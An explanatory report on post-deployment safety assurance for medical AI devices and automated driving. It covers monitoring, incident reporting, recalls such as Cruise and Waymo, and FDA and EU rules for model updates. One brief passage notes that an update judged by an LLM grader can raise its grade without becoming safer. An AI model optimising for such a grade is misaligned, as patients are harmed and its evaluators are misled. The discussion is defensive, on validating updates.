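A result like PRAIM's can go out of date if the patients, scanners or software change. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, a review of 44 studies, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) point out that a model can get worse without any obvious failure, because the computer keeps running normally and the model keeps giving answers. They also found that researchers have proposed many monitoring tools but tested few of them over long periods in realistic conditions.

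A hospital can start by monitoring the model's inputs and outputs. In early 2020, the share of patients who set off a sepsis alert from the Epic model rose from 9% to 21% across 24 American hospitals in the weeks around the first COVID-19 cases. The University of Michigan's hospital switched its alerts off. The increase showed that something had changed, but not whether the model had become less accurate, because the remaining patients really were sicker. A model can also flag the same share of patients every month but flag the wrong ones.

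To measure accuracy, a hospital needs a diagnosis to compare with the software's output. Assess-AI, a registry that the American College of Radiology launched in 2024, uses the radiologist's report. Participating sites submit the software's result for each scan, the radiologist's finding, and details such as the patient's age and the make of scanner. Each site can then see how often the software and the radiologist agree, whether agreement is falling, and how it compares with other sites using the same product. If agreement drops only on scans from one new machine, the cause probably involves that machine. A hospital with only its own data would have much more trouble telling whether a problem was its own or the product's.

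The radiologist's report is available within hours, which is a great advantage, but it can be wrong, and the radiologist may have seen the software's answer before writing it. Suppose 100 patients have a bleed in the brain and the software misses 10. The radiologists find six of those and overlook four. The registry then contains 96 known bleeds, of which the software found 90, so its sensitivity appears to be 94%. If the radiologists come to trust the software and overlook eight of its misses, the registry contains only 92 bleeds and the apparent sensitivity rises to 98%, even though the software hasn't improved and patients are worse off.

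A later, more independent diagnosis avoids this problem but may come too late to be useful. A screening centre might see 15,000 women a year, of whom 120 have breast cancer. At a sensitivity of 80%, screening misses 24 of these cancers. If a new mammography machine lowers the sensitivity to 70%, screening misses 36. The number would normally vary by about five from year to year, so the increase would stand out, but the missed cancers could take up to two years after screening to be diagnosed. The centre might therefore need three years to be reasonably sure that something was wrong, and by then it would have missed about 36 cancers that it would otherwise have found.

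For some conditions, the hospital never learns whether the software was right. A man with a slow-growing prostate cancer that the software missed may die of something else without anyone discovering the cancer. To check for such misses without waiting for outcomes, the hospital can pay a second pathologist to review a random sample of the software's negative results. This would be a sensible addition to a registry, provided the second pathologist can't see the software's answer.

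### Who has the outcome

The company that has to prove a driverless fleet safe owns the fleet, or at least receives its data. The car's sensors record each collision, including those too minor for a person to report. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions with other vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. The company can replay the recording to see what the software detected, and it knows how many miles the fleet drove without incident.

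A fleet operator's cameras don't show how badly someone was hurt, so Waymo requests police reports to identify serious injuries and marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get one in time. The total includes only three serious crashes, so one or two unknown cases could change the result noticeably. A carmaker that sells driver assistance to the public knows even less about crashes, because the owners have the cars. Researchers usually evaluate such features by comparing insured or police-reported crashes of cars with and without them. According to Waymo's summary of this research, automatic emergency braking roughly halves the number of crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead.

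The maker of a medical model is often in a worse position than either. It may receive the image and the model's output, but one or more hospitals hold the records of the patient's biopsy result, treatment and later health. Privacy rules restrict what the hospitals can share. If a hospital removes patients' identities from slides, as one NHS hospital did, the maker cannot match the model's results to later diagnoses without the hospital's help.

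Despite this difference, makers in both domains have a similar legal duty to monitor their products in use. The UN rules require in-service monitoring, and the draft guidance in UNECE's *ADS* (2026) includes reporting templates and thresholds for what counts as a critical occurrence. A car can detect most of these occurrences itself. European device law requires post-market clinical follow-up, in which the maker keeps collecting clinical data on its device and uses them to update its clinical evaluation. Makers of diagnostic software that analyses tissue have an equivalent duty under a separate regulation.

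Device law puts this duty on makers but gives them no right to the patients' records. Makers therefore depend on agreements with a few willing hospitals. These are likely to be large hospitals with good computer systems, and the software may perform worst elsewhere. The AI Act will help a little, because it requires organisations that use high-risk AI to monitor it and tell the maker about risks they find. For medical devices, that requirement now starts in August 2028. In September 2025, the US FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including how to detect drift.

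In countries with national cancer registries, screening programmes could record which version of the software read each mammogram. Researchers could later link those records to the registry and count the cancers each version missed. Results would still take years, but makers would no longer have to rely on each hospital to find its own missed cases.

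## Accident investigations, adverse event reports and recalls

To learn what to fix, engineers need someone to examine a single failure and find out which assumption in the safety case was false, which they can't learn from a crash rate. One failure is enough to prove that a hazard is real, but not to estimate how common it is.

Companies in both domains must report failures, but the trigger differs. In the United States, a company must report a serious crash if its driving system was on shortly beforehand, whatever the cause. A medical device maker must report an adverse event when it has reason to think its device may have contributed. When software misses a cancer, often nobody has reason to suspect the software until years later.

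### Who has to report, and how soon

NHTSA has collected crash reports under a Standing General Order since 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. The table compares its rules with those for medical devices.

| System | Who must report | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing General Order, serious crashes | Makers and operators named in the order | Crashes with a death, a person taken to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck; for an automated driving system (ADS), also a vehicle towed away | 5 days after hearing of the crash |
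| Standing General Order, other ADS crashes | The same companies | Property damage likely to exceed $1,000, or any damage if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the following month |
| FDA, makers | Device manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| FDA, hospitals | Hospitals and similar facilities | Deaths, to FDA and the maker; serious injuries, to the maker | 10 working days |
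| EU vigilance | Device manufacturers | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious threat to public health |

Under the order, a driving system counts as engaged if it was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Without this rule, a company could leave out crashes in which the system handed control back to the driver just before impact. Companies must also report allegations they haven't checked, including those they read in the news.

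The reports don't establish what caused a crash. A company can also ask NHTSA to keep confidential the three items an outsider checking a safety case would most want: the version of the system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA itself can see all three. It has also found that companies sometimes classified driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse, under earlier versions of the order.

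In May 2026, after a public consultation, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning mechanism and rejects requests to add mileage, near misses and independent verification. Verification would delay the reports, and NHTSA can demand more information once it starts an investigation. These limits are reasonable for detecting defects, but they exclude events in which a car does something dangerous without hitting anything. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

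UN Regulation No. 185 will require reports of safety-relevant "occurrences", a term that could include dangerous events without a collision. UNECE's draft guidance includes templates for these reports, but the regulation has not taken effect, so it can't yet be assessed from the reports it produces.

FDA publishes device reports in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. Doctors and patients can add reports voluntarily. FDA warns that the reports may be incomplete or unverified, that they don't prove a device caused harm, and that nobody should use them to calculate rates. In the EU, authorities keep most individual incident reports confidential, and the public mainly sees the safety notices that makers send to customers.

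A device report includes codes for the type of problem. These codes may indicate a software problem, but they usually do not show whether a trained model made a mistake or ordinary code displayed a correct result for the wrong patient.

The two American systems also produce very different numbers of reports. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports to FDA between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the agency's list of 1,357 AI devices. At least 115 mentioned a software or algorithm problem, according to Ground News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a summary of the Reuters article. NHTSA expects about 5,400 reports on automated driving each year, so it would receive 1,401 in about three months. NHTSA's total includes minor damage such as scraped bumpers, so the difference doesn't show that robotaxis are more dangerous than medical AI. Some of the gap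 probably also comes from medical failures that nobody connected with the software.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

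Cruise's lawyers hired the engineering firm Exponent to reconstruct the crash from the car's data. Exponent found that the software had detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull out of traffic. One of the car's cameras captured the woman's legs, but the software did not recognise that a person was trapped.

The hazard was that the car would move after a collision while someone was under it. Pulling over is usually safer than blocking a lane, but only if the car has correctly identified what it hit. The hazard analysis should have covered a fallback that began after the car had assessed a collision incorrectly. Either it did not, or the resulting safeguards were too weak.

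Driving more test miles would have been a poor way to find this problem. Cruise estimated in its recall report that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher frequency, the fleet would have needed 30 million miles for a 95% chance of seeing one, by the rule of three. Cruise's cars had driven about five million miles without a driver. An analyst could have found the hazard without any driving by asking what the car would do if it misclassified an impact.

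Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a crash like this one. By then the company had lost its permits to operate driverless cars in California, partly because of what it had told regulators. Its first reports to NHTSA omitted that the car had dragged a pedestrian. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.5 million to NHTSA and a criminal fine of $500,000 for submitting a false report. The car had recorded the crash in detail, but the regulators depended on Cruise for that information.

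### Waymo and the school buses

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. A child can step out from in front of the bus, so drivers must wait until the bus turns off its flashing lights and pulls in its stop arm.

NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025 because of a news story. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the NHTSA file that opened the investigation, lists one media report, from Atlanta, and no crashes. The Standing General Order did not require Waymo to report these events because they involved no crash.

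Waymo explained the cause in a December filing, which NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted other road users' intentions. The new software could treat a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive the car on to make room.

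Testing before the August release missed the hazard. Neither feature is obviously dangerous on its own, so testing each separately might well have found nothing wrong. The car would also have passed a scenario test that ended once it had stopped for the bus. To catch the fault, the test had to continue until the children were clear and the bus had retracted its stop arm.

Monitoring in use worked better. Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October. The company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. The correction was fast by the standards of either industry, partly because Waymo owned every car.

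The problem continued despite this. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

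The cause given in Waymo's recall report may be correct for the previous autumn's events, but it does not explain this one. Here the car had stopped and sent the right question to a remote assistant. Evidence was missing about the assistant's role, including how well remote assistants can read a bus's signals on a screen and what the car should do if its cameras contradict the answer. A device maker faces the same questions when it relies on a pathologist's check. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and it later added a case from 25 March to its investigation. The vehicle safety specialist Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

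On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall remedy was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time.

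### The TruDi surgical navigation system

TruDi shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations, which take place close to the brain, the eyes and the carotid arteries. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added a machine learning algorithm in 2021. According to a Reuters article that The Independent Variable (2026) reposted as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the change. Since the change, it had received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events.

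The alleged hazard is that the screen shows an instrument in the wrong place and the surgeon damages a vital structure. Two patients who had strokes after their operations have sued, claiming that TruDi misled their surgeons. Gizmodo reports that one lawsuit also alleges the company lowered its safety standard to "80% accuracy" to release the new technology sooner. If that is true, the failure was in the requirements, and a product that passed all its tests could still have been unsafe.

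No court had upheld these allegations when Reuters published its article. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the product in 2024, replied that the FDA reports show only that TruDi was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" linking the AI to any injury.

The company is right about what a single report can prove. The increase from fewer than three reports a year to about 25 is harder to dismiss, but it isn't proof either. If surgeons had reported the same share of problems throughout, the number of operations would have had to grow about ninefold to account for the increase. Neither the number of operations nor the share of problems reported is public. Publicity and lawsuits can also encourage people to report events they would previously have ignored.

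Even an accurate report that the instrument was in the wrong place would not show that the algorithm was the cause. Navigation systems of this kind have to match the patient's head to an earlier scan. If the match is poor, or a tracking sensor moves during the operation, the position on the screen will be wrong even though the algorithm is working as its developers intended. A surgeon can also injure an artery when the display is correct. To distinguish between these explanations, an investigator would need the recorded positions, the scan, the software version and probably a video of the operation. Without a finding about the cause, nobody can tell whether an assurance step failed, or which one, and there is no correction to assess.

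A few reports describe an error by a model. Gizmodo mentions one alleging that Sonio Detect, which analyses ultrasound images of fetuses, labels structures wrongly and assigns them to the wrong parts of the body. This allegation is specific enough for the maker to test on stored images, which makes it much more useful than a report that a patient was injured while the software was running.

### A heart monitor that stopped sending alerts

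The Zio AT, made by iRhythm, is a patch that monitors a patient's heart rhythm for up to two weeks. It sends recordings of suspicious rhythms to technicians, who can alert the doctor. iRhythm uses a deep learning model to help classify the recordings.

iRhythm's patch could transmit only a limited number of recordings. Once it reached the limit, it stopped sending them, even if the patient's heart went into a dangerous rhythm. The response to an arrhythmia could therefore be delayed even if the equipment had detected it. In this case, nobody disputes that the limit existed. iRhythm warned customers about it in September 2022, and FDA criticised the company's handling of the problem in a warning letter in May 2023.

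The model's accuracy played no part in this failure. A retrospective study on stored heart recordings would have missed it, because the model receives every recording in such a study. A hazard analysis of the route from the patch to the technician should have caught it by examining what happened when a very ill patient produced an unusually large number of alerts. Such patients are the most likely to reach the limit, and they need the alerts most.

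The first correction was the warning, which counts as a recall in the United States because the term there includes corrections to products that stay in use. The warning was a weak safeguard because it left clinics to work out which patients might run out of transmissions.

### How often makers recall AI-enabled devices

Many recalls of AI-enabled devices may likewise have little to do with the model, which makes the totals hard to interpret. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, gives the most detailed count so far. It covers 950 devices that FDA had authorised by November 2024. According to MedTech Dive, 60 of them (6%) were associated with 182 recall events. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delays or loss of function.

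Some of the 182 events share a fault. The research letter distinguishes between recall numbers and the issues behind them, because one fault can lead to several recalls, especially if it affects more than one product. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's figures.

About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Testing before release may have missed faults that ordinary use soon exposed. But the figure also depends on the ages of the devices. FDA has authorised many AI devices recently, and one authorised in early 2024 could appear in the data only if its maker recalled it within a year. The share of early recalls will probably fall as these devices get older, even if their safety doesn't change.

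The study also found that devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. This comparison is more informative than co-author Tinglong Dai's statement to MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not been through clinical trials, because the vast majority of all AI devices haven't either.

Similarly, in Ren and colleagues' dataset of 903 devices, those with no public information about supporting clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. Among devices with reports of incorrect use, the estimated rate of recall was 3.3 times as high as among devices without such reports, but the 95% interval runs from 0.97 to 10.7, so the data are also compatible with no difference.

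These results support asking for more clinical evidence, but they can't show that a study would have prevented any particular recall. A study may exist even if the public summary doesn't mention it. A maker that skips clinical studies may also be careless in other ways, and the type of device could affect both whether it has a study and how likely it is to fail. A better analysis would examine whether a reader study or trial could have exposed the fault behind each recall. A trial of the Zio AT might have exposed its fault if it had included enough very ill patients and followed the alerts all the way to the technicians.

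Recalls are also a poor measure of which products are safe, because a company that monitors its product closely will find more faults to correct, while a product that nobody checks may never be recalled. Waymo's recall exposed a failure in its release testing, but the recall also came from monitoring that a less careful company might not have had.

### What an investigator can reconstruct

After a road crash, an investigator can usually compare the company's account with evidence the company does not control. Crash evidence can also be detailed. In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The NTSB reported that the car had been travelling at 17 mph, that video showed it braking, and that the point of impact was near the right headlight. Engineers can also use the car's sensor data to simulate whether an attentive human driver would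 have avoided the collision.

In Austin, the school bus carried cameras that filmed vehicles passing it, so Waymo was not the only source of evidence. The NTSB is also independent of Waymo and of the agency that regulates vehicle safety. But it investigates few crashes, and in the Cruise case the most detailed public reconstruction came from a firm working for Cruise's lawyers.

The United States has no equivalent of the NTSB for medical devices. The FDA can inspect a manufacturer, but hospitals often keep their inquiries confidential, and privacy rules limit access to patients' records. England's independent Health Services Safety Investigations Body examines how care systems fail rather than who is to blame. A body like this could trace an error from the software through the laboratory to the patient, which a manufacturer usually can't do alone.

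Diagnostic software is easier to investigate than a car in one respect, because a biopsy slide may still be in the archive ten years later, whereas a traffic scene is gone within seconds. An investigator who knows which version of the software analysed the slide can run that version on it again and see whether it misses the cancer. The rerun can't show how the software's result affected the pathologist, who may have overlooked the cancer independently, or noticed it and changed their mind after seeing the result. To tell which happened, the investigator would need a record of the pathologist's opinion before and after seeing the result, which is uncommon outside a study.

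It is even harder to separate the effects of an error from the course of the disease. When a car drags a pedestrian, the dragging directly causes injuries. If a man's prostate cancer spreads three years after a false all-clear, it might have spread anyway, and investigators can't tell from a log what earlier treatment would have achieved. They can therefore establish that the software was wrong without establishing whether it harmed him. Device makers must report known malfunctions that could cause serious harm, even if it is unclear whether they did. But to learn of a malfunction, they often depend on a pathologist re-examining the slide, which the pathologist has no reason to do.

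## Evidence that an updated model is still safe

Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses after a software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Because an update can introduce a hazard, the maker needs evidence about the new version and has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies.

An engineer who changes one function in ordinary code can often trace which other functions use it and retest those. Retraining a model can adjust millions of its parameters at once, so any of its outputs might change. The new version can make fewer mistakes overall but fail on cases the old one got right. The invented results below are for a model that reads biopsies, tested on the same 1,000 men with cancer before and after retraining.

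| Type of tumour | Men | Missed by old version | Missed by new version | Newly found | Newly missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 900 | 36 | 13 | 28 | 5 |
| Rare | 100 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 40 | 25 | 30 | 15 |

Overall sensitivity rises from 96% to 97.5%, so a maker that looked only at the overall figure would release the update. But for men with the rare tumour type, sensitivity falls from 96% to 88%. This could happen if nearly all the new training slides showed common tumours.

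New mistakes can also be more dangerous than old ones, because users have learned where to expect the old ones. A pathologist who has trusted the software on rare tumours for two years has no reason to check its results more closely after an update. In experiments published in 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that making an AI adviser more accurate could worsen users' decisions if the update introduced errors where they had learned to trust it. A manufacturer therefore needs to compare the old and new versions case by case and tell users what has changed.

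### The change control plan in the United States

A device maker normally needs FDA's permission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the maker to submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with the device. If FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan exactly.

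FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. It has the same three parts as the December 2024 version, according to a law firm's summary, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

The first part describes the changes. The 2024 text recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, such as retraining on new data or supporting another scanner. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software will apply the changes automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

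The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the maker will carry out each change. The examples in this table are invented.

| Component | What the maker describes | Example for a biopsy reader |
|---|---|---|
| Data | How it will collect and label new cases, and keep test cases away from developers | Slides from five hospitals, two of them reserved for testing |
| Retraining | What triggers retraining, and which parts of the model may change | Retrain after 5,000 new slides, keeping the same architecture |
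| Performance tests | Measures, pass marks and statistical methods | Sensitivity at most two points below the original, overall and for each tumour type |
| Release | How users get the update and learn about it, and how the maker monitors it | A notice on the pathologist's screen, and a return to the old version if missed cancers increase |

In the third part, the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together. Changes that are harmless on their own can cause harm when combined. For example, a maker might retrain a model to ignore faint stains and later add a scanner that makes every stain look fainter, so the model could ignore stains it previously detected.

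FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the most recent version. If the maker tested only against the most recent one, and each update could lose two percentage points of sensitivity, five updates could lose ten points without failing a test. Similarly, under the 510(k) route, the law requires a competitor that uses the device as a predicate to compare its product with the version FDA cleared, not one the maker later changed under its plan. A changed version can become a predicate only after FDA clears it in a later submission.

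Reusing test cases also makes it more likely that an inadequate version will eventually pass by luck. Suppose a maker trains 20 inadequate versions, each with a 5% chance of passing. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. FDA therefore asks how the maker will stop developers from learning too much about the test set. If a version fails and the maker can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, the maker should record the result and not release that version.

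This problem is harder with generative AI, where a maker may use one language model to grade the reports another writes. An update can then raise the grade without making the reports safer. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance sets no validation thresholds for such graders, and proposes that makers get an independent clinical evaluation of any update chosen using one.

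### One change inside the plan and one outside it

In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original's. FDA doesn't give numbers, but if the original detected 90% of episodes and the margin were three percentage points, the retrained model would have to detect at least 87%.

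The maker tests the retrained model on 1,000 stored episodes. False alarms fall significantly. The new version detects 14 episodes that the original missed and misses 19 that the original detected. Sensitivity therefore falls by 0.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 0.6. Even a loss of 1.6 points is within the margin, so the maker can update the label, tell users and release the new version without asking the FDA.

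In FDA's second scenario, the maker finds that its retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. The plan doesn't include that claim or a method for testing it, so the maker must file a new submission. This is sensible even if the model is excellent, because an early warning could lead doctors to treat a patient who would have stayed well.

A listed change can also fall outside the plan if the maker doesn't follow the agreed method. In another example, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so the maker needs to file a new submission.

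It is less clear whether an update may extend a device to new patients. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) lists a new subpopulation among the acceptable changes. In FDA's narrower examples, the maker may improve performance for a group only if the device's authorised use already covers that group.

### A real update and its evidence

Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it with a change control plan, and its maker, IMVARIA, then developed a second version that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026), Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Several of the researchers work for IMVARIA.

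The new version detected 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for the original, and correctly ruled it out in 191 of the 217 patients without it, compared with 188. The two versions gave different results for ten patients, which, given these totals, means the new one was right about eight of them and wrong about two. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of an improvement.

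The plan set the easier requirement of ruling out a loss of ten percentage points in sensitivity or specificity. The new version passed comfortably, but the allowed loss was generous. A fall in sensitivity from 41% to 31% would mean missing about a quarter of the patients the original found.

Using the same patients made the comparison precise because any difference had to come from the software. However, the cases dated from 2005 to 2018, so the test is weaker evidence about patients scanned on newer machines. The design does limit the risk of new errors for patients whose lung capacity is missing, as it was for 29 of the 300, because the software uses the original model for them.

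### How many devices have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found that only 43 of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had an authorised plan. Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026) reports that 72% of the plans' public descriptions covered all four elements the researchers looked for: the changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how the maker would notify users. Among plans that described notification, 70% used changes to the label or instructions and 33% used a notice in the software, which a busy radiologist seems much more likely to see than a label change.

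Other counts don't fit these figures. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) found plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) authorised in 2024. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint with data to April 2026, found 22 radiology devices with plans cleared in 2025 alone. These total 50, more than the 43 in the three-year count. The researchers may have used different definitions, and the public records are also inconsistent. For 9 of the 34 radiology devices with plans in the preprint, the researchers had to resolve a conflict between FDA's database and the device's own summary.

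Most of the changes in the radiology plans involved retraining or optimising the algorithm, or making it compatible with more equipment. None of the public summaries specified how much drift would trigger retraining. The full plans may specify this, but a hospital can't check whether they do.

### Updates under European law

European device law has no direct equivalent of the American plan. A maker needs its notified body's approval to change a certified device in a way that could affect its safety, performance or conditions of use. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the EU's guidance on "significant changes" covers only devices still sold under older certificates. For other devices, how a change is handled depends on the maker's quality system and the notified body.

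The AI Act, which will apply to medical devices from August 2028, is closer to the American approach. A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the maker determined in advance and described in its technical documentation are exempt. The Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. An assessor would learn almost nothing from "We will retrain the model on new data", whereas a list of pass marks would resemble FDA's plan. Device law still applies, so a maker could need its notified body's approval even for a change that the AI Act exempts.

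*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) points out that a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider under the Act. A hospital that retrained a bought model to suit its own patients, in a way the maker had not foreseen, could therefore take on the maker's legal duties.

### Software updates for vehicles

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, governs how carmakers manage software updates. An authority audits the company's software update management system and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. The company must know which software each car has, check that an update is compatible with the car's other parts, assess whether it affects safety or any existing approval, and keep records of these checks.

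Software relevant to an approval can carry an identification number linked to the regulation it was approved under. The number changes if a software change requires an extended or new approval, so an inspector can check whether a car's software matches its approval. The regulation also requires each car to reject tampered updates during installation. If an over-the-air update fails, the car must return to the previous version or go into a safe state.

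Regulation No. 156 requires the manufacturer to check whether an update affects safety, but evidence that a retrained pedestrian detector still detects children, for example, has to be provided under the rules for the system itself. UN vehicle regulations generally require a manufacturer that modifies an approved type to notify the authority, which can then extend the approval or ask for further tests. Because Regulation No. 185 relies heavily on the safety case, an authority assessing a substantial change will have to judge whether the revised safety case still holds. How closely an update is examined will depend largely on which changes authorities treat as minor, and they have no experience yet of deciding this under the new regulation.

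In the United States, a carmaker can send out an ordinary update without federal approval. If the update corrects a safety defect, it counts as a recall, even if every owner receives it overnight. The carmaker must report the defect to NHTSA within five working days of identifying it, notify owners and fix the cars free of charge. NHTSA doesn't approve the fix beforehand but can investigate one that seems inadequate, as it did in 2024 after Tesla updated more than two million cars to address misuse of Autopilot.

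The speed of such fixes is a safety advantage, because a car waiting for a garage appointment keeps its defect for weeks. But a bad update can also reach the whole fleet overnight. A maker can reduce this risk by updating a few cars first, but injury crashes are too rare to reveal a bad version quickly, so engineers have to watch for more common signs of trouble, such as hard braking.

### Regression testing and the safety case

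Before any car gets the update, engineers can run regression tests, which use a library of stored scenarios to find things that used to work and no longer do. The library typically includes situations from the hazard analysis, past failures and difficult moments from real drives. Suppose the old version fails 100 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one fails 80, including 30 that the old version passed. Engineers should examine those 30 first, because they might include a failure that endangers a child, which is more serious than the scraped bumpers in most of the scenarios the update fixed.

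Because recorded traffic can't react to the new software, engineers replace some of it with simulated drivers, and the result depends partly on how realistic those drivers are. Engineers can also run the new version in cars on the road without letting it control them, and record where it would have acted differently, but this doesn't show what would have happened next.

A library also can't test for a failure nobody has thought to include. Waymo could add a scenario for the school bus fault only after discovering it, but could then test every later version against it. If developers keep adjusting the software until it passes the whole library, a perfect score becomes weak evidence of safety, so some scenarios should stay hidden from them.

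Developers then have to update the safety case with the test results. If SMIRK's developers retrained its pedestrian detector on pictures of children, for example, the hazards would stay the same, and the limits on missed pedestrians might too, but the test results for the old detector would no longer apply. The developers would also need to review the check for unfamiliar images, because it might still reject pictures of children. If every claim in the safety case records the evidence and software version it depends on, engineers can find the claims affected by a change without rereading the whole argument.

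Monitoring can show that a safety claim is false even if the software hasn't changed. UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products, calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to claims in the safety case. If a claim depends on cars misreading a stop sign at most once in a million encounters, but the fleet does so once in 100,000, the claim is false even if nobody has been hurt.

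### A connected fleet and separate hospitals

A robotaxi company can send a new version of its model to every car, collect recordings of the situations it handles badly, and replay them overnight. People can label most of the objects in those recordings by sight. The maker of a model that reads biopsy slides can also rerun it on stored slides overnight, but may need new patients to find out whether a new version works on current cases.

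In the invented update, one cancer in ten was of the rare type. The maker needs 139 patients with that type to estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points. If half of all biopsied men have cancer, that means collecting biopsies from about 2,780 men and having experts establish each diagnosis. A hospital that biopsies 500 men a year would take more than five years to provide them. Five such hospitals could provide them in just over a year if all agreed to share their slides and results.

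Pathology has one advantage over driving when imaging hardware changes, because a laboratory can rescan its old glass slides with a new scanner, whereas a carmaker can't re-record past traffic with a new camera.

Hospitals also have a say in when they change versions. Some will want to run the new version in the background first and compare its results with the old one's, which is a good precaution but can leave the maker supporting several versions at once. A report of a missed cancer is then much less useful if it omits the version that analysed the slide.

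Under the FDA's plan, the maker commits to pass marks before it sees the results, a strength that vehicle rules could borrow. The plan would be difficult to use for every driving update, since nobody could have listed a fix for the school bus fault as a planned change. But a carmaker could agree in advance how many newly failed scenarios, and of what severity, would stop a release.

### Models that learn during use

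All these methods work only if the maker can test each version before anyone uses it. A model that keeps learning in a hospital or car could change after every test, and two hospitals that started with the same model would soon have different ones.

Under FDA's guidance, a plan can propose changes that the software makes automatically, or even continuously, and FDA suggests setting clear limits on them. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were "locked", meaning that their algorithms could not change over time.

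Some authorised devices adapt in a more limited way. The iLet insulin pump, which FDA cleared in 2023, starts with the patient's weight and adjusts its doses as it records how their blood sugar responds. The rules for these adjustments stay fixed, so the maker can test them on many patients in advance. Such a device is much easier to assure than a neural network that updates its own parameters.

The AI Act also allows systems to keep learning, but requires the maker to deal with feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from. For example, a biopsy reader that learns from pathologists' reports could miss a cancer and lead the pathologist to report the slide as benign. That report would then enter the training data and reinforce the error.

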